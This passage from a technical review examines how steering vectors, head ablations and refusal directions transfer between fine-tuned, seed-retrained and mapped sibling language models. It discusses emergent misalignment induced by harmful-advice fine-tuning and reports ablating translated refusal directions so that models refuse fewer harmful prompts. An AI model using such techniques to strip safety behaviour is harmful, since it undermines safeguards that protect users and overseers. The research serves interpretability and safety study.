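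The band also applies only to its own training recipe. Chen and colleagues looked at public checkpoints of Tulu 3, a much heavier post-training pipeline for Llama-3.1-8B. The supervised stage changed the graph by 0.33, compared with about 0.04 for their own short LoRA runs on the same base. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the autoencoder settings differed slightly. Two versions trained from the same Tulu 3 parent with different reinforcement-learning methods were about 0.10 apart. Each method has only one checkpoint, so the effect of the methods can't be separated from chance.

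### Siblings trained on different harmful advice

Different training data adds another source of variation. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B-it with their base models. In many categories of misaligned behaviour, fine-tuning raised the average score, but the standard deviation between versions of the same base was larger than the average change. If the changes followed a normal distribution, at least 16% of those versions would have scored lower than their base model.

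Models can converge on some behaviours even when their training data differs. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of harmful example starts to misbehave on unrelated topics. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, describe a 2025 study in which Soligo and colleagues found similar misalignment directions in independently fine-tuned models. Soligo and colleagues also showed that such a direction can suppress misaligned behaviour across models.

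Haseeb and Tahir asked whether the similarity extends to particular attention heads. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the same LoRA recipe, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. In each copy, they computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 23 from misaligned and aligned answers. They then inserted each head's output from the fine-tuned copy into the base, one head at a time, and measured how far this moved the base's activation in that direction.

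Of the 368 heads before layer 23, three were among the top five in all three copies: heads 1 and 4 in layer 21 and head 3 in layer 18. Top fives chosen at random would almost never overlap this much. However, heads just before layer 23 influence it most directly, so some overlap was likely.

To test whether the heads matter for behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each copy's own top five with those the base model would have produced. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table shows the share of answers that another language model judged to be misaligned but coherent:

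| Fine-tuned on | Unmodified | Top five heads reset to base | Random heads reset to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter in the finance and sports copies. In the medical copy, most of the misalignment remained, and the advantage over random heads was 10.6 points (95% interval 1.7 to 20.2). Each figure is based on 16 answers to each of nine prompts.

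They also exchanged the outputs of the three shared heads between copies while the models processed the same fixed answers, and measured how strongly each model preferred the misaligned answer. Here a recovery of 0 means that the borrowed outputs did no better than the base model's, and 1 means that they did as well as the copy's own:

| Outputs taken from | In the medical copy | In the finance copy | In the sports copy |
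|---|---|---|---|
| Medical copy | – | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Finance copy | 1.10 | – | 1.04 |
| Sports copy | 1.19 | 0.98 | – |

The heads are largely interchangeable by this measure. The medical copy's heads recovered the least in the other copies, but they also had the smallest effect in their own, so they may do the same thing more weakly. The fixed answers all came from the medical copy, and the test measured whether a copy preferred a given answer, not whether it would produce one.

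The study also did only one run for each kind of data, so it isn't clear whether the differences between the copies come from the data or from the seed. A second medical run with a different seed might share four of the top five heads with the first, or only three.

The copies may converge because they amplify something already present in their base. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions and removed it from the activations throughout fine-tuning. This prevented broad misalignment, while removing a random set of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the model without fine-tuning it produced misalignment, and at high strengths produced more than fine-tuning had. If copies rely on the same directions from their base, they would likely respond to the same intervention.

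### The same trait taught by different methods

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, kept each trait fixed and varied how models acquired it. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have an unusual trait, usually to see whether interpretability methods can find it. The traits were a set of false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military. The main base model was OLMo2-1B, and the second was Gemma-3-1B-it.

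Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods for each trait. Six started from the finished chat model and trained it on example conversations, documents describing the trait, or preference pairs, each with or without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh built the trait into OLMo's original preference training. They adjusted the amount of training until the resulting models showed the trait about equally often, mostly within 6 percentage points of the seventh version.

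The trait was nevertheless much easier to detect in some siblings than in others. One of their tests takes the average difference between a model's activations and its ancestor's, converts it into next-word probabilities, and adds up the probability of words related to the trait. These are the results for the submarine trait at layer 14 of 16:

| Training method | Responses showing the trait | Probability of trait-related words |
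|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs, built into original training | 80.5% | 0.012 |
| Preference pairs, mixed with other data | 77.5% | 0.073 |
| Preference pairs only | 74.9% | 0.101 |
| Conversations, mixed with other data | 76.6% | 0.008 |
| Conversations only | 75.2% | 0.003 |

The values differ by a factor of about 30 between fine-tuned copies that behave almost alike. The ranking of the methods also changed with the trait, the base model and the detection technique, although building the trait into the original training usually made it hard to find. Replacing the submarine training data with newly generated examples also made the trait harder to detect, even though the method was the same and the rate of submarine mentions was similar.

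Szablewski and colleagues also steered each model by adding its own difference vector while it answered unrelated prompts, such as a request for a story. A second language model that didn't know the trait tried to guess it from the answers. Its success again varied between siblings. Steering revealed the food preference better at the middle layer, but the submarine habit better at a layer near the end of the model.

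The steering strength had to be set separately for each sibling because their text became incoherent at different strengths. In a small informal check, Szablewski and colleagues gave all siblings with the same trait the lowest of their individual strengths, and steering became less revealing in the models where it had worked well. Giving them all the highest strength didn't help the models where it had worked badly, so too little strength alone doesn't explain the weak responses. It is unknown why the limits differ. Some of the vectors may contain more that is unrelated to the trait, which would disrupt the text at lower strengths.

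Chance seems to explain little of this variation. Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with the data in two other orders, and the results changed little compared with the differences between methods. But they did this only for the cake beliefs, which were generally hard to detect. If most scores are near the bottom of the scale, reruns will score similarly even if the models differ.

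### Weighing convergence against divergence

The misalignment results suggest that siblings share internal mechanisms, while the model organism results suggest that the training method can matter a great deal even when behaviour is the same. But the studies measured different things. Haseeb and Tahir tested whether parts of one sibling work in another. Szablewski and colleagues used each model's own vector to measure how visible the trait was on unrelated prompts. Two siblings could share a direction and still differ in how strongly it shows up on such prompts.

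The behaviours also differ in origin. Broad misalignment seems to draw on directions the base model already has, so separate runs can converge on the same solution. False beliefs about cakes are new to the model, which may store them differently depending on the kind of training data. The training method also differed, since the misaligned copies were all trained with one recipe. Either factor could explain the contrast, and neither study varied both.

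Neither study carried a fixed vector from one sibling to another. Sinii and colleagues did, between the Math and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The loss was only about one percentage point, but the recovery was −0.34 because the Instruct model gained so little from its own vectors. The two siblings had also been trained very differently, so they are a poor guide to reruns of a single recipe.

The corrigibility vector is more likely to carry over than a vector for a newly taught trait, because Llama-2-7B-Chat already responded to it before any customer-service training. If the billing and support versions were trained with the same recipe, the team can reasonably start with the same layer, direction and strength in both. If one version learned from conversations and the other from preference pairs, the team will probably need to retune the strength, and a failure in one version would be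 little evidence about the other.

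## Models retrained from scratch with a different random seed

Suppose Meta retrained Llama 2 from new random weights and turned it into a chat model in the same way. The corrigibility vector would still have the right number of coordinates for this copy, but it would point in an arbitrary direction. The residual stream of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, and two unrelated directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The index numbers that identify particular heads and neurons would be just as arbitrary. The two copies might still contain parts that do the same jobs at similar depths, and researchers have tested this in much smaller models, mostly with fewer than half a billion parameters.

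### Collections of models that differ in their seed

These tests need several models that share a training recipe but not a seed. The table lists four such collections, as described by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*:

| Collection | Parameters | Training runs | Saved checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | One size of BERT | 25 | 28 intermediate ones, for five runs |
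| GPT-2 replications | 124 and 355 million | 10 in total | 600 per run |
| Pythia | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | 10 per size | 154 per run |
| Llama-2-7B replications | 7 billion | 10 | 21, not public |

Van der Wal and colleagues added nine runs to the original Pythia run at each model size. Every run lasted 143,000 steps and covered about 300 billion tokens of English text. Each new seed changed both the initial weights and how the software packed documents into training batches, so a difference between two seeds could come from either.

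Average accuracy was similar across the seeds of each size, but the models often disagreed on individual questions. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds at the end of training was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If models choose each of four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 62% of questions.

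Two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters, were clear outliers. Their training loss spiked and their accuracy dropped. Statistics of their weights had started to deviate long before the accuracy did. An intervention's failure in a damaged run is weak evidence about ordinary runs, so it makes sense to check a retrained copy's training loss before trying the intervention on it.

### When and where previous-token heads appear

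Trott used the nine new seeds at four of these sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) to study heads that attend to the previous token. For a head h and a sentence of n tokens, he calculated

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n,

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token i to the token before it. A value of 0.8 means that the head directs 80% of its attention to the previous token on average. Trott ran ten English stories of about 1,000 words each through every model at 16 checkpoints, and recorded the highest-scoring head each time.

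In nearly all runs, this score rose sharply around step 1,000, when the models had seen about 2 billion tokens. A single function of training step explained 95% of the variance across all runs. The trajectories of two models of the same size trained with different seeds had a correlation of 0.99 on average, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the score started to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

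These correlations probably make the timing look more precise than it is. Pythia has no saved checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so seeds that differ by a few hundred steps can look identical. Two curves that stay low and jump at the same checkpoint will also correlate strongly even if they otherwise differ. Still, the heads do emerge within the same short part of training, since the whole rise happens in roughly the first 1% of steps.

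The position of the previous-token heads was less consistent. Pythia-14M has six layers with four heads each, and the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Across the four sizes, the strongest heads tended somewhat to be in the middle layers. Trott also tried a different measure, which divides a token's attention to the previous token by its attention to itself. This changed the results on position but not those on timing, so the exact layers depend partly on how a researcher defines the head.

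The study measured attention, not causal effect. A head can attend to the previous token even if later layers hardly use its output. Trott names this as a key limitation. His results show where a researcher might intervene but not what the intervention would do.

### Word senses and the heads behind them

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, did test causal effects, but only in the main runs of two Pythia sizes. They studied how models separate the senses of an ambiguous word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They used 504 sentence pairs for which people had rated how closely the two uses of a word are related. For each pair, they measured the distance between the model's activations for the word in the two sentences, then calculated R², the share of variance in the human ratings that these distances explain. R² reached 0.15 in Pythia-14M and 0.52 in Pythia-410M,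 compared with 0.64 for human raters.

In the main run of Pythia-14M, heads 1 and 2 in layer 3 began to attend to the modifier ("marinated" or "friendly") at about the time R² rose. By the end of training, 76% of head 2's attention from the noun went to the modifier. When Rivière and Trott inserted a short phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", head 1 still attended to "friendly", but head 2 mostly attended to "of". Head 2 therefore seems to be largely a previous-token head that helps with word senses because English usually puts the modifier directly before the noun.

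To test whether the heads matter, they disabled the matrices that determine where a head attends, either by setting them to zero or by resetting them to their values at step 1. They did the same to heads 3 and 4 in the same layer as a control. The table shows how much more R² fell for the target heads than for the controls, averaged over the course of training:

| Ablation in Pythia-14M | Extra fall in R² | Extra fall as a share of the intact model's R² |
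|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0.03 | 21 percentage points |
| Reset to step 1 | 0.05 | 33 percentage points |

In Pythia-410M, the effect was about 30 times smaller, and it disappeared at the layer with the highest R². That model has 384 heads, compared with 24 in Pythia-14M, so other heads may do overlapping work. The responsible head can also change within a single run. In Pythia-14M, disabling head 1 did more damage early in training, and disabling head 2 did more damage later.

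In an appendix, Rivière and Trott repeated part of the analysis on the nine other seeds of Pythia-14M. R² rose sharply at similar steps in every seed, although its final value varied. The largest changes in attention again came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most strongly to the modifier was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest, a split that resembles the two-peaked outcomes Zhao and colleagues found. Rivière and Trott report no ablations in these seeds, so it is unknown whether the heads in layer 4 matter as much as those in the main run.

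They describe the seeds as having seen identical batches, but van der Wal and colleagues, who trained the models, varied the batches too. So the initial weights may not be the only reason the head ends up in one layer or the other.

If the strongest head is equally likely to be any of the four heads in layer 3 or the four in layer 4, the label "layer 3, head 2" would carry over to roughly one seed in eight. The broader label "layer 3 or 4" would have been correct in all nine seeds. With so few seeds, however, that result is still consistent, at the usual 5% level, with up to 28% of future runs having their strongest head in another layer.

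### Few individual neurons recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons in five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different seeds. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron i in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated with it most strongly. Some correlation will arise by chance among so many neurons, so they subtracted a baseline:

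excess correlation of i = average over the other copies of (best match among real neurons − best match among random mixtures of neurons).

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, about 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.2%. A neuron with a close match in one copy usually had a close match in all of them. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

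Many of the neurons that recur have a simple interpretation. One is active when the previous token contains a comma, and another in medical text. Gurnee and colleagues also found recurring roles by looking at neurons' effects on the rest of the network. Some neurons in late layers make a set of tokens, such as single-digit numbers, more likely, while others, typically in even later layers, make such a set less likely. Other neurons can effectively switch off an attention head by making it attend to the first token.

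The share of neurons counted as universal depends heavily on the cut-off, and Gurnee and colleagues say that no principled cut-off exists. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied a similar method to five copies of GPT-2 small, three quarters of the way through training. They counted 11.3% of neurons as universal with a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5, and 2.4% with 0.6. More than 80% of the neurons that had a match at one checkpoint still had one at the next, 100,000 steps later.

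Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off all the universal neurons changed the output far more than switching off all the others. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 small hardly needs 94% of its neurons, which is implausible. They may have used a smaller control group, but their description is unclear. The test is therefore weak evidence that recurring neurons matter more than others. Biderman and colleagues give another reason for caution. In image recognition, neurons that respond to a single class of image once seemed a promising way to explain how networks work, but later research found that they harmed performance and were left over from early training.

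For most neurons, a retrained copy has no close counterpart that a researcher could switch off instead. The copy can still hold the same information, spread over different combinations of neurons. Van der Wal and colleagues trained new probes in every Pythia model for seven language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, and the probes performed similarly across seeds at each model size. Gurnee and colleagues cite a 2016 study which found that independently trained networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but represent them with different axes. A learned map between two copies' coordinates may therefore work where matching single neurons fails.

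### Circuits and large-scale structure

Tigges and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that circuits are also more consistent in outline than in detail. According to van der Wal and colleagues, various types of specialised attention head emerged in that study's Pythia models after 2 to 10 billion training tokens, regardless of model size. These included induction heads, heads that move a name to the end of a sentence, and heads that suppress copying. Biderman and colleagues add that the specific neurons involved changed considerably.

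Those findings mainly concern different model sizes and stages of training. They are still relevant to retraining, since models of different sizes can't share initial weights. They also suggest that a list of components can become outdated within a single training run. A researcher who compares two seeds should therefore use checkpoints from the same step, or changes during training may look like differences between seeds.

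Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four seeds of a very small transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. They gave each token in a text a profile of 16 numbers, one per head. To get each number, they made small random changes to the model's weights and checked whether the changes to that head's weights that made the model worse overall also made it worse at predicting that token. If so, the head supports the prediction. They then plotted the profiles on a two-dimensional map, with similar profiles close together.

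The maps of the four seeds looked strikingly alike. Beginnings of words, ends of words, numbers and repeated sequences occupied similar regions in each. Yet the heads behind this structure had different numbers, as the table shows, with both layers and heads counted from 0:

| Seed | Previous-token heads (layer 0) | Current-token head (layer 0) | Induction heads (layer 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 6 and 7 |
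| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 3 |

Switching off head 6 in layer 1 would remove an induction head in seeds 1 and 3 but not in seeds 2 and 4. Even if the head were chosen by function instead of position, switching off one induction head would remove the only one that researchers identified in seeds 2 and 3 but leave another working in seeds 1 and 4.

The agreement on layers is not very informative, because an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so a two-layer model has only one possible layer for each type. The maps are similar partly because most of the variation between profiles, about 95% in the seed that Wang and colleagues studied most closely, lies along a single direction. That direction mainly reflects whether the heads as a group support or oppose a token, so it can look the same in two copies even if individual heads have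 exchanged roles. Wang and colleagues judged the similarity by comparing the maps visually, and they also saw differences. A group of space characters separated from the rest during training in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4.

### How equal accuracy can hide different algorithms

The copies described so far do the same thing with different parts, but copies can also solve a task in different ways. Gurnee and colleagues cite two 2023 studies of small networks on this point. Zhong and colleagues showed that several algorithms can implement modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Chughtai and colleagues studied group operations, a broader class of rules for combining elements that includes modular addition, and described the evidence for universality as mixed.

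A simplified example with two invented networks shows how this can happen and why it matters for interventions. Both networks add two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 10 and give the remainder after division by 11, so 7 + 8 gives 4. Both place each number n on a circle at the angle θn, where θ = 360°/11.

The first network multiplies coordinates:

1. It computes X = cos θa · cos θb − sin θa · sin θb, which equals cos θ(a + b).
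2. It computes Y = sin θa · cos θb + cos θa · sin θb, which equals sin θ(a + b).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score X · cos θc + Y · sin θc, which equals cos θ(a + b − c). The score is highest when c is the correct remainder.

The second network averages the two points:

1. The midpoint M = (M₁, M₂) lies along the angle θ(a + b)/2, and its signed distance from the centre is cos(θ(a − b)/2).
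2. The network doubles the angle by computing X = M₁² − M₂² and Y = 2M₁M₂. This gives X = k · cos θ(a + b) and Y = k · sin θ(a + b), where k = cos²(θ(a − b)/2).
3. It scores the answers in the same way as the first network, which gives k · cos θ(a + b − c).

Since 11 is odd, no two numbers lie exactly opposite each other on the circle. This means k is never zero, so both networks answer all 121 possible questions correctly. But the vector (X, Y) always has length 1 in the first network, while in the second its length k falls from 1 when a and b are equal to 0.02 when they are five steps apart on the circle.

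Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 0.1 to (X, Y), pointing towards the answer 0. In the first network, this turns (X, Y) by at most 5.7°. An answer changes only if (X, Y) turns by more than 16.4°, half the angle between neighbouring answers, so no answer changes. In the second network, for the 22 questions where a and b are five steps apart, the added vector is about five times as long as (X, Y), and the network answers 0 to all of them. The intervention also changes some answers where a and b are four steps apart, but no others.

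The same intervention at the same site has no effect on one network's answers but overrides the other's on almost a fifth of the questions. The highest score can predict this difference, but accuracy can't. That score is always 1 in the first network, but in the second it falls as a and b move apart. Comparing how two copies' confidence varies between prompts is therefore an easy way to look for different algorithms, although similar confidence doesn't prove that the algorithms are the same.

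Differences of this kind can also affect behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Biderman and colleagues describe work by Li and colleagues (2025), who trained hundreds of small models and found that particular attention patterns correlated with the models' behaviour on data unlike their training data. With that many copies, a researcher can treat each one as a data point and test whether an internal measurement predicts behaviour. A predictive measurement could help with pooled recipes by showing which group a new copy belongs to before anyone tries an intervention. However, a correlation across copies doesn't show that changing the attention pattern in one of them would change its behaviour, so an intervention chosen with the help of such a measurement would still need to be tested.

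### What a recipe can specify for a retrained copy

Suppose a researcher trains another copy of Pythia-14M and wants to disable the head that links an ambiguous noun to its modifier. From the existing seeds, the researcher would know the head's function, the kind of prompt that reveals it, and which two layers to check first, but not the head's number. They could also skip checkpoints from before about step 1,000, when the head is unlikely to have formed. To find the head, they would measure attention to the modifier in the eight heads of layers 3 and 4, and then in the other 16 if none stands out. This takes little computing power, as Trott ran similar attention measurements on a laptop.

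The recipe shouldn't fix the number of heads either, since even the tiny models of Wang and colleagues differed in how many induction heads they had. The researcher could switch off the highest-scoring head, then the top two, and so on, and compare each step with switching off the same number of control heads from the same layers. If R² hardly falls, the copy may depend on other heads or use a different method, and the researcher can't tell which from attention alone.

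For the retrained version of Llama 2, the team would derive a new corrigibility vector from the original 400 or so questions. It could start near layer 13 with the old strength, but it should test every layer again and adjust the strength as needed. The seed studies give little support for relying on the old layer, because they cover far smaller models and simpler functions, and none compared the best layer for a steering vector across seeds.

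## Translating an intervention between copies with a learned map

The team could derive a new corrigibility vector for the retrained Llama 2 because it still has the original questions. If it had only the vector, it would have to convert the vector's 4,096 numbers into the new copy's coordinates. Researchers do this by running the same prompts through both models, recording pairs of activations, and fitting a map that predicts the new copy's activations from the original's.

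If x is a source activation written as a row of numbers, a linear map with an offset has the form M(x) = xW + b. For a difference of means v = mean(a₊) − mean(a₋), the offset cancels:

M(mean(a₊)) − M(mean(a₋)) = vW.

The translated vector is therefore vW, and the team needs only the matrix W.

### When a vector needs translating

A fine-tuned copy usually keeps its parent's coordinates, so a vector from the parent doesn't need a map. A copy retrained from another seed needs one, and a compressed fine-tuned copy can too. Sweeney notes that two compression methods, SliceGPT and QuaRot, rotate the residual stream. If the team compressed the customer-service model this way, it would answer much as before, but the old vector would point in the wrong direction. Because the compression software sets the rotation, the team could apply the same rotation to the vector without fitting a map.

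When the relation between the coordinates is unknown, researchers can choose between four kinds of map:

| Map | What it assumes | Free choices for 4,096 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both models number their coordinates alike | 0 |
| Reordering with sign changes | Each coordinate has one counterpart, possibly reversed | 4,096 positions and 4,096 signs |
| Rotation | Coordinates mix, but lengths and angles stay the same | About 8.4 million |
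| General linear | Each target coordinate is a weighted sum of source coordinates | About 16.8 million |

Only a general linear map can connect models with different numbers of coordinates. It is also the easiest to overfit. With fewer prompts than source coordinates, it can usually reproduce the target's activations on those prompts perfectly, even if the researcher has paired them at random. Researchers therefore often use ridge regression, which chooses W to minimise

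‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where the rows of X and Y are the two models' activations, with their averages subtracted. The penalty λ discourages large weights, and testing the map on new prompts shows whether it has learned anything general.

More restricted maps can overfit too. When Sweeney shuffled the activations so that paired activations no longer came from the same text, the best reordering still reversed the sign of about half the coordinates. Many minus signs in a fitted map are therefore no evidence that the coordinates are really reversed.

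Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, explain why a general linear map might work between separately trained models. Suppose both models represent an input with the same features at the same strengths, u, but store different projections of them, uP₁ and uP₂. If the source's projection preserves everything the target's contains, a fixed matrix converts the source's into the target's. The hypothesis requires the models to share training data and a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), as copies that differ only in their seed do. Bello and colleagues tested maps from smaller to larger models and report that steering vectors kept their effects. In one example, a vector for dogs from Gemma-2B made Gemma-9B continue an unrelated text with a remark about a dog-catcher.

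### Tests with an artificial relabelling

To find the best reordering, Sweeney measures how strongly each source coordinate i varies together with each target coordinate j, which gives a table C. The method then pairs the coordinates so as to maximise

Σ |C(i, π(i))|,

where π(i) is the partner of coordinate i, and reverses a coordinate if its entry in C is negative. Taking absolute values is essential, because the true partner of a reversed coordinate has the most negative entry in its row. Sweeney randomly relabelled models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tried to recover the relabelling. Matching without absolute values found about half of the partners, while matching with them found all of them.

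Sweeney also tested whether a known relabelling preserves an intervention's effect. A LoRA correction trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative had to work in a relabelled copy of its own base model. The table shows accuracy:

| Version of the correction | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| In the original model | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| No correction in the relabelled copy | 52.5% | 74.0% |
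| Applied unchanged | 62.2% | 77.0% |
| Reordered, signs ignored | 52.3% | 79.5% |
| Reordered with signs | 94.4% | 95.0% |

In TinyLlama, Sweeney did the same with steering vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. When translated with the correct order and signs, the vectors had the same effect as the originals to within 0.00003. The ten largest coordinates of the original and translated vectors shared almost no index numbers, so a list of important coordinates from the original model would have been useless in the relabelled copy.

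These tests confirm the algebra, but they say little about trained copies, because the two models compute the same function. Sweeney therefore also carried sentiment vectors between Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, without any artificial relabelling. The effect is the shift in a difference between log-probabilities, so higher is better:

| Map | Base to Math | Math to base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.176 | 0.938 |
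| Reordering only | 1.133 | 0.891 |
| Reordering with signs | 1.144 | 0.851 |
| Rotation | 1.342 | 0.794 |

Rotation helped transfer in one direction and hurt it in the other, and neither form of reordering did better than the unchanged vector. The map with signs also overfitted, since it reversed 29 coordinates on one collection of text but none of these reversals appeared in all four collections that Sweeney tried. When two models share a base, a fitted map can therefore introduce errors without correcting any.

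In a third experiment, Sweeney fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on news classification and another on restaurant and business reviews, then averaged their weights. The merged model classified 91.2% of news items correctly. When Sweeney relabelled one copy's coordinates before averaging, accuracy fell to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four categories. A map that only reordered the coordinates gave 24.9%, while one that also corrected their signs restored accuracy to 91.3%. The copies' coordinates had therefore still matched after separate training, and a fitted map was needed only after the relabelling.

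### Models from separate pretraining runs

Reordering fails when models don't share a base. Sweeney fitted maps between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from separate pretraining runs, and measured R² on new text. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the prediction is worse than using the target's average activation. R² was −0.97 without a map and between −0.74 and −0.72 with the two kinds of reordering. It rose to 0.15 with a rotation and 0.47 with ridge regression.

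Only 15 of the 1,536 coordinates had the same partner and sign in all four collections of text. Six of the 15 were reversed, and Sweeney pushed each of these in one model and its partner in the other. The resulting changes in output had a correlation of 0.19 with the sign reversed and −0.02 without the reversal. A few coordinates seem to have real counterparts, but far too few to transfer a steering vector that spreads over all 1,536.

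Sweeney's evidence on copies that differ only in their seed comes from two models with 10 million parameters. Averaging their weights raised the loss by up to 1.68 above the level expected from the two models. Reordering reduced this to 0.66, and allowing sign changes as well reduced it to 0.42. Some of the difference between the models was therefore in labelling, but reordering and sign changes couldn't fully align them. The experiment didn't test whether an intervention on one model would work on the other.

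### Three tools and 110 pairs of models

Armstrong and colleagues tested general linear maps on all 110 ordered pairs of their 11 instruction-tuned chat models. They used ridge regression on activations from the last token of each prompt, scaled to length one. They carried three tools:

- **Refusal:** a direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, which they added on 64 new harmless prompts to cause refusals.
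- **Correctness:** the average difference between correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions, which they used to choose answers in ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA.
- **Sentiment:** a probe from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

Only the refusal direction changes what the model does. The other two read its activations.

The basic map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine subject areas. Armstrong and colleagues then added unlabelled prompts of the kind each tool works on (harmful and harmless instructions, candidate answers, or film reviews). These prompts didn't overlap with those used to define the tools. The table shows average recovery, except for sentiment, where it shows accuracy. The targets' own sentiment probes scored 89.5%.

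| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| With prompts of the tool's kind | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| With similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Random source direction, ordinary questions | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

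The refusal results cover ten targets and the ARC results nine, because the native tools barely worked in the others.

For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough, giving an average recovery of 102%. Of the 500 runs (100 pairs with five analysis seeds each), 97% recovered at least 80%, and the weakest recovered 44%. These figures come from a single strength for each target, so values above 100% don't mean that carried directions are better than native ones. Over the whole range of strengths, recovery in one analysis seed was 95% with the full set of added prompts and 67% with ordinary questions alone.

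Removing refusals was harder. The added prompts raised recovery only from 71% to 82%, because ablation removes a direction at every layer and the map had translated it at only one. The translated direction fell furthest short in Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. Removing the model's own direction at all layers left 12% of harmful prompts refused, while removing the translated one left 88%. The likely cause was scaling the activations to length one, because the model's own direction also failed when Armstrong and colleagues calculated it from scaled activations. They then fitted a separate map for each layer and removed a different translated direction at each. On average, this recovered 101% of the effect of removing the models' own layer-specific directions. In Phi-3-mini, the translated directions now left 33% of harmful prompts refused, compared with 48% for the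 model's own.

Armstrong and colleagues also carried the correctness and sentiment tools between four base models and the instruction-tuned models. With the added prompts, recovery was 93% to 101% for TruthfulQA and sentiment, and 61% to 92% for ARC. The 61% comes from transfers between different base models. The results for a base model and its own fine-tuned version were higher:

| Tool | Direction | Ordinary questions | With prompts of the tool's kind |
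|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Base to fine-tuned | 44% | 80% |
| | Fine-tuned to base | 34% | 92% |
| TruthfulQA | Base to fine-tuned | 85% | 99% |
| | Fine-tuned to base | 98% | 101% |
| Sentiment | Base to fine-tuned | 90% | 101% |
| | Fine-tuned to base | 107% | 97% |

Each row averages at most four pairs with one analysis seed. The comparison doesn't include unmapped tools, so it doesn't show whether these closely related copies needed a map. Armstrong and colleagues left refusal out because base models don't refuse reliably, so the table doesn't show whether a map would fix the poor transfer of refusal directions from base to fine-tuned models.

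### How the coverage score works

A map can only learn how a direction translates if the prompts used to fit it vary along that direction. Armstrong and colleagues turned this idea into a score. Suppose the target's activations are a linear function of the source's, Y = XA, apart from noise. The native counterpart of a source direction d is then dA. Ridge regression gives

W = (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′Y = SA, where S = (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′X.

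The carried direction is dW = (dS)A. In effect, the map replaces d with dS before translating it. The coverage score is the share of d's length that survives:

c = ‖dS‖ / ‖d‖.

For a case with two coordinates, let X′X = diag(100, 1) and λ = 10. The prompts then vary a lot along the first coordinate and very little along the second. S multiplies the first coordinate by 100/110, or 0.91, and the second by 1/11, or 0.09:

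| d | dS | c | Angle between d and dS |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.91, 0) | 0.91 | 0° |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0.09) | 0.09 | 0° |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.55, 0.07) | 0.55 | 46° |

The map preserves most of the direction (1, 0) and shrinks (0, 1) to a tenth of its length without turning it. Rescaling would restore the original length, but it would also enlarge the noise that W contains from the target's activations. Relative to its length, the carried version of (0, 1) is ten times as noisy as that of (1, 0). For (0.6, 0.8), rescaling can't help even without noise, because the map removes most of the second coordinate and turns the direction by 46°.

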